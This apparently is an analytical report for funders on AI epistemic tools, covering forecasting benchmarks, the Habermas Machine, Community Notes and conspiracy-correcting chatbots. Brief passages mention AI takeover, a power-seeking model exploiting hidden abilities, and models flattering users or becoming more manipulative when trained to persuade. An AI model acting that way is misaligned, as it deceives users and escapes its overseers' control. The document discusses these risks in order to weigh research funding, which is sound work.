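The port in the earlier example had a forecast that was right 80% of the time. Funders of real tools have to get such figures from experiments, and some kinds of tool have been tested far more than others. Forecasting tools compete in regular public contests with known answers, and fact-checking tools have several years of field data from X. Most of the evidence on tools that help groups find agreement comes from one set of trials in 2023. The experiments also measured different things, such as accuracy, agreement, belief or the spread of a post, so a 20% improvement in one can't be compared with a 20% improvement in another.

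### AI assistants for human forecasters

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues ran the best-known trial in November 2023 and reported it in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024). They asked 991 people from an online panel to forecast six numbers, such as the closing value of a stock index and the number of migrants who would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December. Everyone could consult a chatbot. One group's chatbot was GPT-4 Turbo, then among the strongest models, instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Another group had the same model, instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened before. The control group had a much weaker model, instructed not to give forecasts.

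Both groups that used GPT-4 forecast more accurately than the control group. The control group's average error was 0.89 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.68 (24% lower) for people with the careful chatbot and 0.64 (28% lower) for people with the biased one. The biased chatbot's own forecasts were very inaccurate. Its forecast for the number of AI papers posted online in December was more than four times too high, yet the people who used it still had smaller errors on that question than the control group.

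The careful chatbot didn't come out ahead because of one question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, on which its own guess was about half the true figure. Without that question, the careful chatbot reduced errors by 41% and the biased one by 29%. But the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

No group worked without a chatbot, so the trial can't show how much an assistant helps compared with none, although the researchers thought the control chatbot did little except keep people engaged. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) also points out that the trial doesn't isolate the reason for the gain. The gain may come mostly from preventing very large errors. People who have to supply their own figure for Bitcoin's computing power can be wrong by a factor of a thousand, and almost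 any number from a capable chatbot would prevent that. If so, experienced forecasters would gain much less, although the trial found no consistent sign that weaker forecasters gained more.

A more recent pilot suggests that the average effect hides large differences between users. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), small teams in Berkeley forecast Polymarket questions, some with an AI model and some without. The table gives Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always answering 50% would score 25.

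| Who made the forecast | Number | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI models alone | 4 | 5.5 |
| Polymarket's prices | | 3.5 |

The people who used the AI to check a guess they had already made did worse than someone who knew nothing about the questions. Ming's notes suggest that they used it to support their own reasoning rather than challenge it. Many people would think checking their own guess is the responsible way to use a chatbot, so the result deserves a larger test.

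However, Ming sorted people into these styles afterwards, based on how they had worked. The nine who did best also scored much higher on intellectual humility and curiosity, and might have forecast well without help. A fairer comparison is between everyone who had AI and everyone who didn't. Weighted by group size, the AI users averaged about 13.6, hardly better than the 14.7 of people without it and far worse than the models alone. Even that small difference may be luck, because there were only 26 teams and teammates discussed the questions together. Ming is preparing a larger trial with a plan registered in advance.

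### AI forecasters against superforecasters

If models alone beat most people who use them, it is more important to compare AI systems with the best humans. The main test is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Each round has 500 questions. A program generates half from databases on subjects like share prices and armed conflicts, and the rest come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. Nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due, so a model can't have memorised them. As Epoch AI explains, scores run from 0 to 100, and an uninformed guess gets 50. Before an adjustment for the difficulty of the questions, the score is (1 − √*B*) × 100, where *B* is the Brier score.

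AI systems have caught up with superforecasters quickly. In October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters had 0.081 (lower is better), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The institute expected models to match superforecasters in late 2026, but it found in July that some already had, including entries from xAI, Google DeepMind and Cassi AI. Cassi's system, which ranked highest, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. The institute also listed 17 newer entries whose preliminary results were ahead of superforecasters on the database questions. On 11 August Cassi's system was slightly ahead of superforecasters on the market questions too, by 76.6 to 75.6.

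The 2024 human forecasts came from 39 superforecasters, who answered only once. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published about a week after the July results, objects that these people worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and teams consistently beat individuals in randomised research. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, but the objection is fair. The institute planned another round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

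Everyone who answers a market question in the test is shown what its market price was ten days before forecasts are due. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, calculated in *The Copier Line* that someone who copied this price would score about 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen. None did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for a few of the 527 appearing to beat the price by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each does beat the price if tested alone, without that allowance.

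The institute's own baseline models typically scored 68.1 with the market price and 51.5 without it, which is hardly better than guessing. These models are simpler than Cassi's system, which can search for information itself. Even so, a funder should be careful with scores on market questions, because most questions that a ministry or a safety team needs answered have no market. Market prices may also be least reliable where accuracy matters most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms. The crowds' forecasts generally matched how often events happened but showed systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

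Scores from different months can't be compared either, because the scale shifts with the difficulty of the whole pool of questions. The superforecasters' published score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their two-year-old forecasts hadn't changed.

Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by recruiting professionals for every contest. It combines the ten best bots into a team and compares their score with that of a team of professionals. The bots were behind by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026, Wilson reports. Good Judgment wrote in July that the professionals had led every contest "by a large margin", which was true of 2025 but not of 2026. Combining bots helps only if they are good. A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals. Four of the ten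 professionals also beat every individual bot.

Metaculus also runs a seasonal cup in which people and bots compete on the same questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI system won it for the first time in September 2026, and that others came second and fifth.

This success may not extend to conditional questions about a policy's effects. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts told the blog's writer that they expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. They hoped to have a better measurement within a few months. Until then, funders have much less evidence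 about conditional forecasts, the kind that helps most with choosing a policy.

### AI-written statements for groups that disagree

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to help groups find common ground. Each member writes an opinion on a question. One language model drafts several statements for the whole group, and another predicts how strongly each member would endorse each draft. The members then criticise the most promising statement, and the system revises it.

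*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that researchers tested the AI mediator on 5,734 UK residents in April and May 2023. Participants rated its statements higher than those of human mediators for quality, clarity, informativeness and fairness. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) notes that just over 56% preferred the AI's statement, where 50% would have been a tie. The human mediators were ordinary participants picked at random, and professional mediators would have been harder to beat.

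The groups were less divided after the process than before it, and their views converged more than in discussions without a mediator. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), participants approved more strongly of statements revised to take account of their criticisms, even after allowing for the extra time and effort. The first drafts represented majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones overrepresented minority views. That might be more welcome in a discussion meant to hear everyone than in a statement meant to represent the group.

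The system's main attraction is that it is quick and can work with many groups at once, so its small margin over human mediators matters less than it seems to. A city could hardly find mediators for a thousand small groups in one evening. But *Habermolt* (2026) points out that each person still has to read, write and come back for the next round, so AI mediation doesn't remove the main burden on participants. Some people may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes another study in which certain groups were much less willing to accept AI in deliberation.

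*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises Volpe's philosophical argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, and that Habermas never held that discussion should aim at consensus. In practice, a system that looks for the statement most people will endorse could succeed by leaving out whatever they disagree about. For example, a group divided over a new tax might all endorse a statement that the tax system should be fair, and still be no closer to a decision.

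The trials measured approval and agreement, which are useful in a negotiation. They didn't measure whether people's beliefs became more accurate, and a group can agree on something false. No independent team appears to have repeated the trials on a similar scale. The trials used a language model several generations older than current ones, which would probably write better statements.

### What a Community Note does to a post

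Several teams have found that a post spreads less once X shows a Community Note on it. An early study on the platform found that notes reduced reposts by up to 34%, according to *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025). Researchers outside the company usually can't randomly assign notes to posts, so they estimate how a post would have spread without a note, using its earlier growth and similar posts that had none. Using this kind of method, *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) estimated that notes cut further growth in reposts by about 55% for right-leaning posts and 42% for left-leaning ones. Notes also had a larger effect on posts with pictures or videos than on text-only posts.

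Another team first estimated an average reduction of 61%, then found in a later analysis that notes had no effect on engagement with misinformation. The two results are compatible, though *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) calls the combination curious. The 61% was for posts that received a note, while the later analysis tested whether engagement with misleading posts fell across the platform when X introduced the programme. Most of those posts got a note late or not at all.

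A hypothetical example with plausible numbers shows how large the gap can be. A misleading post would get 1,000 reposts without a note, but a note that halves further spread appears after the first 700. The note prevents 150 reposts, or 15% of the total. If only one in five misleading posts gets a note, the programme prevents 3% of all such reposts. A study of the whole platform could easily miss an effect that small.

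Very late notes may do harm, since *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* found signs that they draw attention to posts people had stopped sharing. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) reports that replies to a post become angrier when it has a note, and that accounts that receive notes can gain followers. It also cites a finding that posts labelled misleading get 37% fewer reposts than posts labelled not misleading. That finding compares two different kinds of post, so it doesn't measure the effect of the note itself.

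By one estimate, a note also roughly doubles the odds that people delete their own misleading posts, for example from 2% to about 4%. In survey experiments, notes helped readers identify misleading posts more accurately. Readers also trusted notes more than a bare warning that fact-checkers had looked at the post, whatever their politics, presumably because a note gives a reason.

### Notes written by AI

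AI writers could help a great deal even if their notes were no better than people's, because speed and coverage limit what notes can do. X has let outsiders connect AI writers since September 2025. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built one that searches the web, checks whether it has enough evidence and then drafts a note. Between November 2025 and January 2026 it published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

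Raters liked the AI's notes more and tended to describe them as more neutral and better sourced. On a scale from 0 to 100, politically neutral and left-leaning raters scored them about 10 points higher, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 1 point higher. This matters because a note needs support from both sides before X shows it. The AI did especially well on posts about health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are easy to find, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated images and other content.

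Despite the better ratings, X showed only 13% of the AI's notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. At the time, an AI writer could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so about two-thirds of the human notes were written earlier and collected more ratings. When Li and Bakker used only the ratings of people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher on average, but the share that would have been shown did not differ significantly. Li and Bakker were also testing their own AI writer.

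X's larger system has since overcome the delay. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that one AI writer produced 52% of the notes X showed in June 2026. Its notes used only 22% of the ratings, which are scarce because volunteers provide them. It was also the first to propose a note on 60% of the posts it covered. By September 2026, X was showing 86% more notes a day than just before AI writers were introduced.

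Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes and built this AI writer, think it adds to what people write, and point out that 42% of posts with a helpful note have only AI notes. But a volunteer who sees that an AI has already proposed a good note has no reason to write another, so some of those posts might have got a human note if the AI hadn't written one. The 86% increase was measured between two dates a year apart, and other things may have changed in that time.

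Neither study measured belief or reposts. If AI notes work as well as human ones once they appear, the gain from speed could be large. In the example above, a note that arrives after 500 reposts instead of 700 would prevent 250 further reposts instead of 150. These figures are calculated rather than measured, but X has the data to check them.

### Chatbots that correct false beliefs, and fact-checks that confuse readers

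Unlike a note, a chatbot can respond to the particular reasons a person gives for a belief. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested this in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) by asking 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory in three rounds of conversation, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found one misleading and none false.

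A team with some of the same researchers got a similar result in 2025, including when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. This suggests that the result came from the arguments rather than from special trust in machines.

Another experiment from 2024 found that an AI fact-checker could make people's judgement worse. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, Matthew DeVerna and colleagues showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to more than 2,000 Americans. Some participants also saw what an early version of ChatGPT had said about each headline. It labelled 90% of the false headlines as false, but was unsure about most of the true ones and called some of them false. Overall, ChatGPT's verdicts didn't make participants significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks written by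 people did. Participants became less likely to believe true headlines that ChatGPT had wrongly called false, and more likely to believe false headlines when it said it was unsure.

These results are consistent. Nearly all the conspiracy theories were false, so any good argument against them moved people toward the truth. Half the headlines were true, so a checker that doubted almost everything was bound to mislead people about true ones. The headline experiment also used a weaker model that couldn't look up recent news. Li and Bakker's note writer could search, wrote nothing when it lacked evidence, and had to satisfy human raters before X showed its notes to everyone. A current model with web search would surely recognise more true headlines, but readers would probably still follow it when it was wrong.

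The biased forecasting assistant fits this pattern too. It gave bad forecasts, but many of its users would have made worse ones. Whether a tool helps depends on how accurate it is compared with its users' unaided judgment, and on whether they can tell when to ignore it. Ming's participants who checked a prior guess had decent models and still did badly, apparently because they used the models to confirm what they already believed.

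Someone could also use a persuasive chatbot to mislead people. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This is another reason not to judge a tool by how much it changes people's minds.

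### How much of this a funder can rely on

Different teams have repeatedly found that notes reduce the spread of the posts they appear on, although nearly all the evidence comes from one platform. Two organisations using different questions and scoring have found evidence that AI systems forecast as well as top human forecasters. The conspiracy result has held up in further experiments, but some of the same researchers ran them. Independent teams need to repeat the forecasting-assistant trial and the Habermas Machine trials with current models. The repeat of the forecasting-assistant trial should include a group that works without AI, and the repeat of the Habermas Machine trials should include professional mediators.

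Very few of these studies checked whether an effect lasted. The main exception is the conspiracy experiment, which followed participants for two months, a short time compared with how long people hold such beliefs. Lasting effects matter less for forecasts, because a forecast is useful if someone uses it once at the right moment, but we lack evidence on whether people use them.

Almost none of the studies measured decisions that people had to make at work. Reposting and deleting are real behaviour, but they are very different from approving a budget or delaying a product. The closest evidence comes from retail. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a large field experiment in which automatic AI forecasts did best when demand was uncertain and the period was short, while forecasts that people had adjusted did better in stable conditions over longer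 periods. That experiment measured accuracy, but a study of bakeries also measured business results. AI help made forecasts of the next day's sales more accurate and reduced waste, but it also lowered total sales.

Simple arithmetic explains the bakery result. Suppose a loaf costs $1 to make and sells for $4. An unsold loaf loses the baker $1, but running out loses $3 for every customer who leaves without one. The baker should therefore bake somewhat more than the forecast. A baker who trusts a new, more accurate forecast and bakes exactly that number will throw away less bread but run out more often, and could earn less than before. This would look like a success in a trial that recorded only forecast errors, so funders should ask researchers to also record how many loaves the bakers made and sold.

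## Which tools should be funded first?

Companies such as Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind now make the most accurate AI forecasters. A philanthropy that paid for another one might change very little, even if the tool were excellent, because somebody else would have built one as good within months. So besides looking for evidence that a kind of tool works, a funder has to guess what would happen without the grant, and whether the same money would do more good next year or in another field.

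### Will companies build it anyway?

Coefficient Giving designed the sound-reasoning half of its last call for proposals around this question. It expected AI companies to keep improving their models at valuable, easily measured tasks. It also expected them to remove gross errors, such as invented court cases in legal work, because those errors drive customers away.

Customers may never notice subtler faults. Suppose a model judges a merger slightly more favourably when the wording of the question suggests that the user supports it. The answer reads well and contains no false statements, and the user has no second answer to compare it with. The market is even less suited to correcting flattery, because mild flattery often makes users more satisfied. Coefficient Giving thought companies would have a steady incentive to get this wrong.

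It therefore recommended tests for faults that don't reduce companies' sales. It suggested, for example, checking whether models can explain their own answers. The tester asks a model to justify an answer, changes the factor the model cites, and asks the original question again. If a model attributes its rejection of a loan to the applicant's low income, but still rejects the loan after the tester doubles the income, the explanation was wrong.

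This is difficult because a funder has to predict what companies will do. An embarrassing news story could suddenly give companies a commercial reason to fix a fault they had neglected. Public test scores might do the same, and Coefficient Giving hoped they would make developers compete to improve.

A funder can partly check its predictions about what will improve without a grant against the past. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared many AI safety benchmarks with the general capabilities of dozens of models, and found that scores on many of the benchmarks rose closely with capability. A funder could run a proposed honesty test on 20 models from the last two years and make the same comparison. If the more capable models score much better, next year's models will probably improve without a grant. If their scores are flat or falling, companies aren't fixing the problem. Flat scores alone don't justify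 a grant, though, because a test that assigned scores at random would also produce them.

Accurate forecasting is a weak candidate for funding by this standard, because people who can make money from AI forecasting don't need a grant. *AIA Forecaster* reported in November 2025 that an AI system's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters on ForecastBench. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a startup founder whose AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months.

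But traders pay only for forecasts of things they can trade. In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours points out that there is much less commercial pressure to predict other things, or to build tools for reasoning about ethics. So it makes sense to apply the test to the questions a tool will answer rather than to forecasting as a whole. A system that predicts the effects of a proposed AI law might need a subsidy, even though one that predicts interest rates doesn't.

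### Putting understanding ahead of building

In the 2024 essay for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden suggests a different way to choose. Finnveden wants AI to become good at understanding the world before it becomes much better at building new technologies. Understanding includes forecasting, policy analysis, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, while building includes programming, biological research, robotics and AI research. New technologies could cause accidents, above all an AI takeover, or help someone make a biological weapon. Better understanding might help people avoid these outcomes.

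The order of progress matters more than the total amount. A government has time to write rules if it learns that a laboratory technique is dangerous six months before anyone can use it, but six months afterwards the harm may already have happened.

This helps a funder only if one kind of ability can be sped up more than the other. Finnveden gives four reasons to think so. Building usually has better feedback, since an engineer can run a program and see whether it works. Precise mathematical models are also easier to make and more useful in building. Technology tends to divide into specialised parts, while understanding a crisis means combining messy information from many fields. Finally, understanding is more often political, so people have to correct for bias. So the methods that improve one ability may do less for the other.

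Finnveden acknowledges exceptions to all four points and only suspects that the overall argument is right. Short-range forecasting is an important exception to the point about feedback because the answers arrive within days or weeks, which is one reason companies have improved it so quickly. The argument gives more support to work on long-range forecasts and policy analysis, where feedback is poor. The argument also depends on who gets the understanding, since a general who can predict a rival's response more accurately might decide that an attack is safe.

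In *Project ideas*, Finnveden (2024) favours projects that draw out AI models' existing abilities over projects that add new ones. People can't benefit from a model's hidden abilities, but a power-seeking model could still use them. Drawing these abilities out shows people how capable the model is and lets them use it to supervise other AI systems. By this standard, research into how to get a model's honest best judgement is a better use of funding than training a more powerful forecaster.

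### How the bottleneck moves

Forethought adds that the best use of money will change as AI does more of the work of building tools. Around 2024, the main limit was the quality of the models. A fact-checker built on a model that misread its sources would be unreliable, however carefully it was designed. By 2026, existing models were good enough for many useful tools, and the main limit was whether anyone decided to put in the effort to develop them.

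Once AI can do most of the research and programming, a funder will be able to get development work done by paying for computing power. Computing power will then become a bottleneck, because automated researchers need it to reason, run experiments and perhaps train specialised models. Adoption will be another, since even a cheap and excellent tool is no help if the right people don't use it. The last will be ground truth, because automated researchers can improve a tool only if they have some way to tell a better answer from a worse one.

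Human experts can often judge a tool's answers, but their time will become expensive relative to everything else. Suppose a tool costs $1 million today, with $800,000 for engineering and $200,000 for experts to judge its answers. If AI cuts the engineering cost by 90%, the total falls to $280,000, and the experts account for 71% of it. A good method for judging answers is therefore likely to keep its value longer than a well-written program.

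Forethought gives no dates for these shifts, so a funder can't skip straight to the later bottlenecks. If automated research arrives slowly, ordinary development will stay scarce for years. Forethought applies the argument to three kinds of tool and reaches different conclusions about each.

**Forecasting** needs the least help, because forecasts can be checked against what happens, investors are probably willing to fund it, and a good track record should help persuade users. Forethought would fund data and especially models trained only on text from before a certain date. Researchers could ask a model with a 2015 cutoff about events in 2020 and score its forecasts immediately, instead of waiting five years to test a method.

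Reliably dated text is hard to collect because news sites edit old articles, so a page dated March may contain a correction from June that gives away the answer. Finnveden describes one team that used only a few websites with reliable dates, which meant giving up most of the web. A company also has to decide whether to train a model on text in date order before an expensive training run begins, and it will want to see smaller trials first. Philanthropies could pay for those trials, and for public collections of dated text and automatically written questions. A trading firm might build the same collections, but it would have little reason to share them.

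**Misinformation tracking** is more urgent. The main danger is trust lock-in. Building a good tool now takes editorial judgement and subject knowledge, which responsible organisations tend to have more of. Once computing power can replace much of this, a rich political campaign could build an equally polished tool. Forethought concludes that funders should support open tools that outsiders can inspect, and get them into use early.

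Early use could entrench a mediocre tool. Forethought replies that some tool will be first anyway, and that careful people shouldn't leave that role to others. This is a good reason for a careful group to enter the field, but not to fund every early fact-checker. A grant is likely to matter most where no trusted tool exists yet, and so less on the platform X, which already has one.

Tools for **conceptual research** call for the most caution. They might help people think about whether some AI systems deserve moral consideration. Such questions have no known answers to check against, so a tool trained on users' ratings could become very persuasive without becoming more accurate. Forethought worries that people might adopt these tools too easily. Funders should pay for research on how to train and test them, and be wary of paying to promote them.

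One way to begin is to find methods that help people correctly answer questions with known answers, then use those methods on questions without known answers. Finnveden is optimistic about this approach. But a method that helps people find an error in a computer program might not help them with a moral question, and there would be no known answer to check against to detect the failure.

### Build now or wait?

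Better models often make a tool cheaper to build. Suppose a tool would cost $600,000 today but $100,000 in a year, when AI can do most of the programming. Building it now would give people an extra year of use, worth $300,000, but would cost $500,000 more, so the funder should wait.

Two other benefits could change the answer. A year of use might produce records of what officials asked and what they then decided, worth $150,000 to the makers of later tools. The early version might also have a one-in-five chance of persuading a ministry to prepare for better ones, which would be worth $500,000, or $100,000 on average. The benefits of building now then add up to $550,000, and the funder should go ahead. In general, building now is better if

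*U* + *D* + *I* > *C*₀ − *C*₁,

where *U* is the value of early use, *D* the value of lasting data, *I* the value of influence on what comes later, *C*₀ the cost now and *C*₁ the cost later.

The funder may be able to do even better by buying now only what won't get cheaper. If it could collect the same records for $60,000 without building the tool, it would gain $90,000, compared with $50,000 from building everything now, and it could build the tool next year.

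Waiting can sometimes even save time. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* works this out for a scientist with a fixed budget, when the computing power that money can buy doubles every 18 months. A calculation that would take *T* months on today's computer finishes after

*s* + *T* × 2^(−*s*/18)

months if the scientist first waits *s* months and then buys a faster one. Waiting helps only if *T* is more than about 26 months. A five-year calculation would finish about a year earlier if the scientist did nothing for the first 22 months.

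Most grants for epistemic tools fund projects too short to finish much sooner by starting later. Even if the speed of software development doubled every six months, a one-year project that started at the best possible time would finish only about two weeks earlier than one that started now. The main reason to wait is therefore to save money. Some work doesn't speed up at all. For example, a forecasting service needs two years to build a two-year public record.

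Experiments on which kinds of AI advice help people forecast the next few years also have to start before those years are over. Researchers can test a future AI model on old events if they have kept later information out of its training, but they can't make people forget what happened.

Forecasting is a good example of a capability that can improve while funders wait. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, a leading model released in October 2024 had a Brier score of 0.117, and one tested a year later scored 0.102 (lower is better). A grant that produced the same improvement of 0.015 would have paid only for what everyone got free by waiting a year.

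Builders can improve on a plain model's forecasts by adding scaffolding, software that guides the model through steps such as searching for news and combining several forecasts. Astral Codex Ten cites a Metaculus estimate that good scaffolding is worth about nine months of model progress, though several people in the field thought that was too low.

Such a lead may not last. *Helpful vs. Harmful Complexity for Forecasting*, written by a tournament competitor, expresses doubt that scaffolding matters much, because many of the simpler improvements are built into the next models. Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*, which questioned 39 developers after a tournament in late 2025, concluded that scaffolding makes a much larger difference once everyone is using the best models. Both could be right, since scaffolding may decide who wins this season's tournament and still be obsolete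 by next year. Funding it would then make sense for a company trying to win, but would be a poor use of charitable money.

Qureshi argues for acting now because even a small gain in time could be important. If tools for verifying an AI safety agreement arrived a few months sooner, companies or governments might reach the agreement before building the dangerous systems. Qureshi compares this with COVID-19 vaccines, which arrived in late 2020 although researchers had proved the underlying technology in the mid-2000s. The comparison is loose, since nobody could have made that vaccine before the virus appeared. But more preparation might have saved months, and it could do the same for these tools. An applicant who relies on this argument should name the decision the tool would arrive in time for.

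### The pull towards work that is easy to measure

Funders like clear results, and forecasting supplies them. Coefficient Giving was more confident in forecasting, so its call leaned that way, which was reasonable given what it knew. But AI companies also prefer tasks that are easy to measure, so a funder that backs the work it is most confident in will tend to choose the work that companies are most likely to do without its funding.

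Even easy measurements can be misleading. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims that AI had matched human forecasters, discusses an early result based on 177 old Metaculus questions. The AI system had a Brier score of 0.0934 and the human crowd had 0.0952 (lower is better). The researchers had applied a statistical correction to the AI's probabilities but not to the crowd's. Without the correction, the AI scored 0.0999, which was worse than the crowd.

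Another problem is that AI systems can score well by copying market prices. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. The Financial Times later found that an AI system did no better than the market at forecasting US interest-rate decisions. A funder who saw only the scores might mistake copied prices for forecasting skill and pay a lot for information that is available for free.

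Funders could set aside part of the budget for work that has no good measure yet, and spend some of that money on developing one. For instance, a team might propose an AI tool that helps officials understand a technical dispute. The funder could first pay for an experiment in which officials answer factual questions about the dispute before and after using a simple version of the tool. If they do worse afterwards, the tool is misleading them, even if they enjoyed using it. The experiment costs much less than a finished product, and other teams could reuse the questions.

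A reserved budget can also protect vague projects that will never show results. To limit this, the funder could ask each applicant to say in advance what finding would make them stop.

### Could the tools speed up dangerous AI?

Better epistemic tools might also make AI more dangerous. A large set of forecasting questions is useful training data, and a popular benchmark gives companies a new target. Forecasting is part of planning, and Qureshi worries that AI systems that plan very well could take power from people, and that work on forecasting might improve their planning.

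Coefficient Giving defended its grants by pointing to their modest size and practical focus, and by arguing that such tools could make models more transparent and better calibrated. It also tried to write the call so that it wouldn't reward work on agents or deception.

An ordinary grant is too small to speed up general AI progress much. If AI companies spend $10 billion a year on general progress, and a $10 million grant is as effective as their own money, the grant adds 0.1%, or less than nine hours of extra progress in a year. The same grant could be a large addition to a field as small as AI for epistemics.

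The argument is weaker for benchmarks, because a good one can influence far more money than it costs. Coefficient Giving counted on this when it hoped public scores would make companies compete. A funder who expects a test to have a large effect on honesty can't ignore its effect on other abilities. Competition is fairly safe when a test rewards models for admitting uncertainty, but a test that rewards them for winning arguments could make them better at manipulation.

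The objection is a reason to avoid certain projects, not the whole field. Qureshi thinks fact-checkers are much safer to build than tools for strategic planning or persuasion. Finnveden would like models trained without any information about the past century, which would be excellent for testing long-range forecasts. Training them would take huge amounts of artificial text, but Finnveden doesn't recommend research on how to train models with it, because the results would be too useful for AI capabilities in general. That is a sensible limit, and companies will probably do that research anyway.

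### The same money could go to technical AI safety

Since the dedicated forecasting fund closed, many of these proposals have had to compete for money with work on making AI systems safe. Rosenberg accepts this competition for his institute. But in the discussion of *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, he argued that "AI measurement" deserves its own place in the budget, alongside technical safety and AI governance, because it helps funders choose among projects in those areas.

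Suppose a philanthropy has $100 million for AI safety and spends $1 million of it on measurement. The measurement is worth funding if it makes the other $99 million about 1% more effective. To get that gain, the philanthropy has to move money because of the results, for example by shifting $5 million to projects that do 20% more good. If it would make the same grants whatever the results, it should spend the $1 million on safety research instead. Rosenberg's argument therefore supports a small measurement budget for a funder that is willing to change its plans, but not a permanent share for any particular organisation.

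Qureshi's assessment is also moderate. 80,000 Hours would like a few hundred more people to work on AI tools for better decisions, but thinks many people could do even more good on its top-priority problems. It considers the area immature and is uncertain which work would be most useful. Forethought is more optimistic and would like many more people to join. They disagree partly about how soon tools could be ready, since a tool that arrives after the critical decisions would do far less good than safety research.

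Some projects serve both purposes, such as scalable oversight, which is research on how people can use AI help to check the work of an AI system more capable than they are. Finnveden includes it among the best epistemic projects because the same methods could help an official judge an AI system's advice. However, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already have teams working on it, so a philanthropy should look for parts they may neglect. One is how well the methods work on political questions, where checking a claim, for example about the effects of a proposed agreement between the United States and China, is very different from finding a flaw in computer code.

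### Three proposals ranked

Three hypothetical teams each ask for $1 million over two years. The first would build a more accurate forecaster. The second would run a public honesty test on every major AI model and publish the scores. The third would place staff inside a government agency to get forecasts used in its decisions.

The staff proposal resembles work that a member of the Swift Centre described in the same forum discussion. They wrote that they were about to advise an influential committee on its forecasts and scenarios. They complained that philanthropies had never funded this sort of application, although Open Philanthropy had paid for the centre's workshops for British policymakers.

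We can compare the proposals by assuming that every government decision is like the port's choice about a flood barrier, and that free AI forecasts are right 80% of the time. Under these assumptions, a forecast is worth $3.2 million to an agency that acts on it.

- The new forecaster would be right 85% of the time, which adds $0.95 million per decision. It could help with 40 decisions a year at many agencies, until free models catch up.
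- The honesty test has a one-in-four chance of making companies remove a bias a year sooner than they otherwise would. The bias costs users $20 million a year, so the test is worth $5 million.
- The staff would work on ten decisions over the two years. They would get the agency to act on a quarter of the forecasts it would otherwise have ignored.

The two remaining assumptions are how often agencies already act on forecasts and how long the new forecaster stays ahead. The low and high figures for uptake, 12% and 67%, come from the study of American cities, where the higher rate applied to changes that fitted an existing routine. The table gives the value of each proposal in millions of dollars.

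| Proposal | 12% uptake, nine-month lead | 12% uptake, 18-month lead | 67% uptake, nine-month lead | 67% uptake, 18-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate forecaster | 3.4 | 6.8 | 19.1 | 38.2 |
| Public honesty test | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Staff inside an agency | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Under the assumptions in the first column, the staff come first and the forecaster last. Under those in the last column, the order is reversed. In the middle columns, doubling the forecaster's lead only moves it to second place, but raising uptake reverses the whole order even if the lead stays at nine months.

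With a nine-month lead, the forecaster outperforms the staff once uptake reaches about 22%. The American cities adopted 27% of the proposed changes overall, which is too close to 22% for a funder to rely on a general average. A few days of interviews could be enough to decide where $1 million should go. The funder should ask the agencies that would use the forecaster how many forecasts they received last year and how many of those changed a plan.

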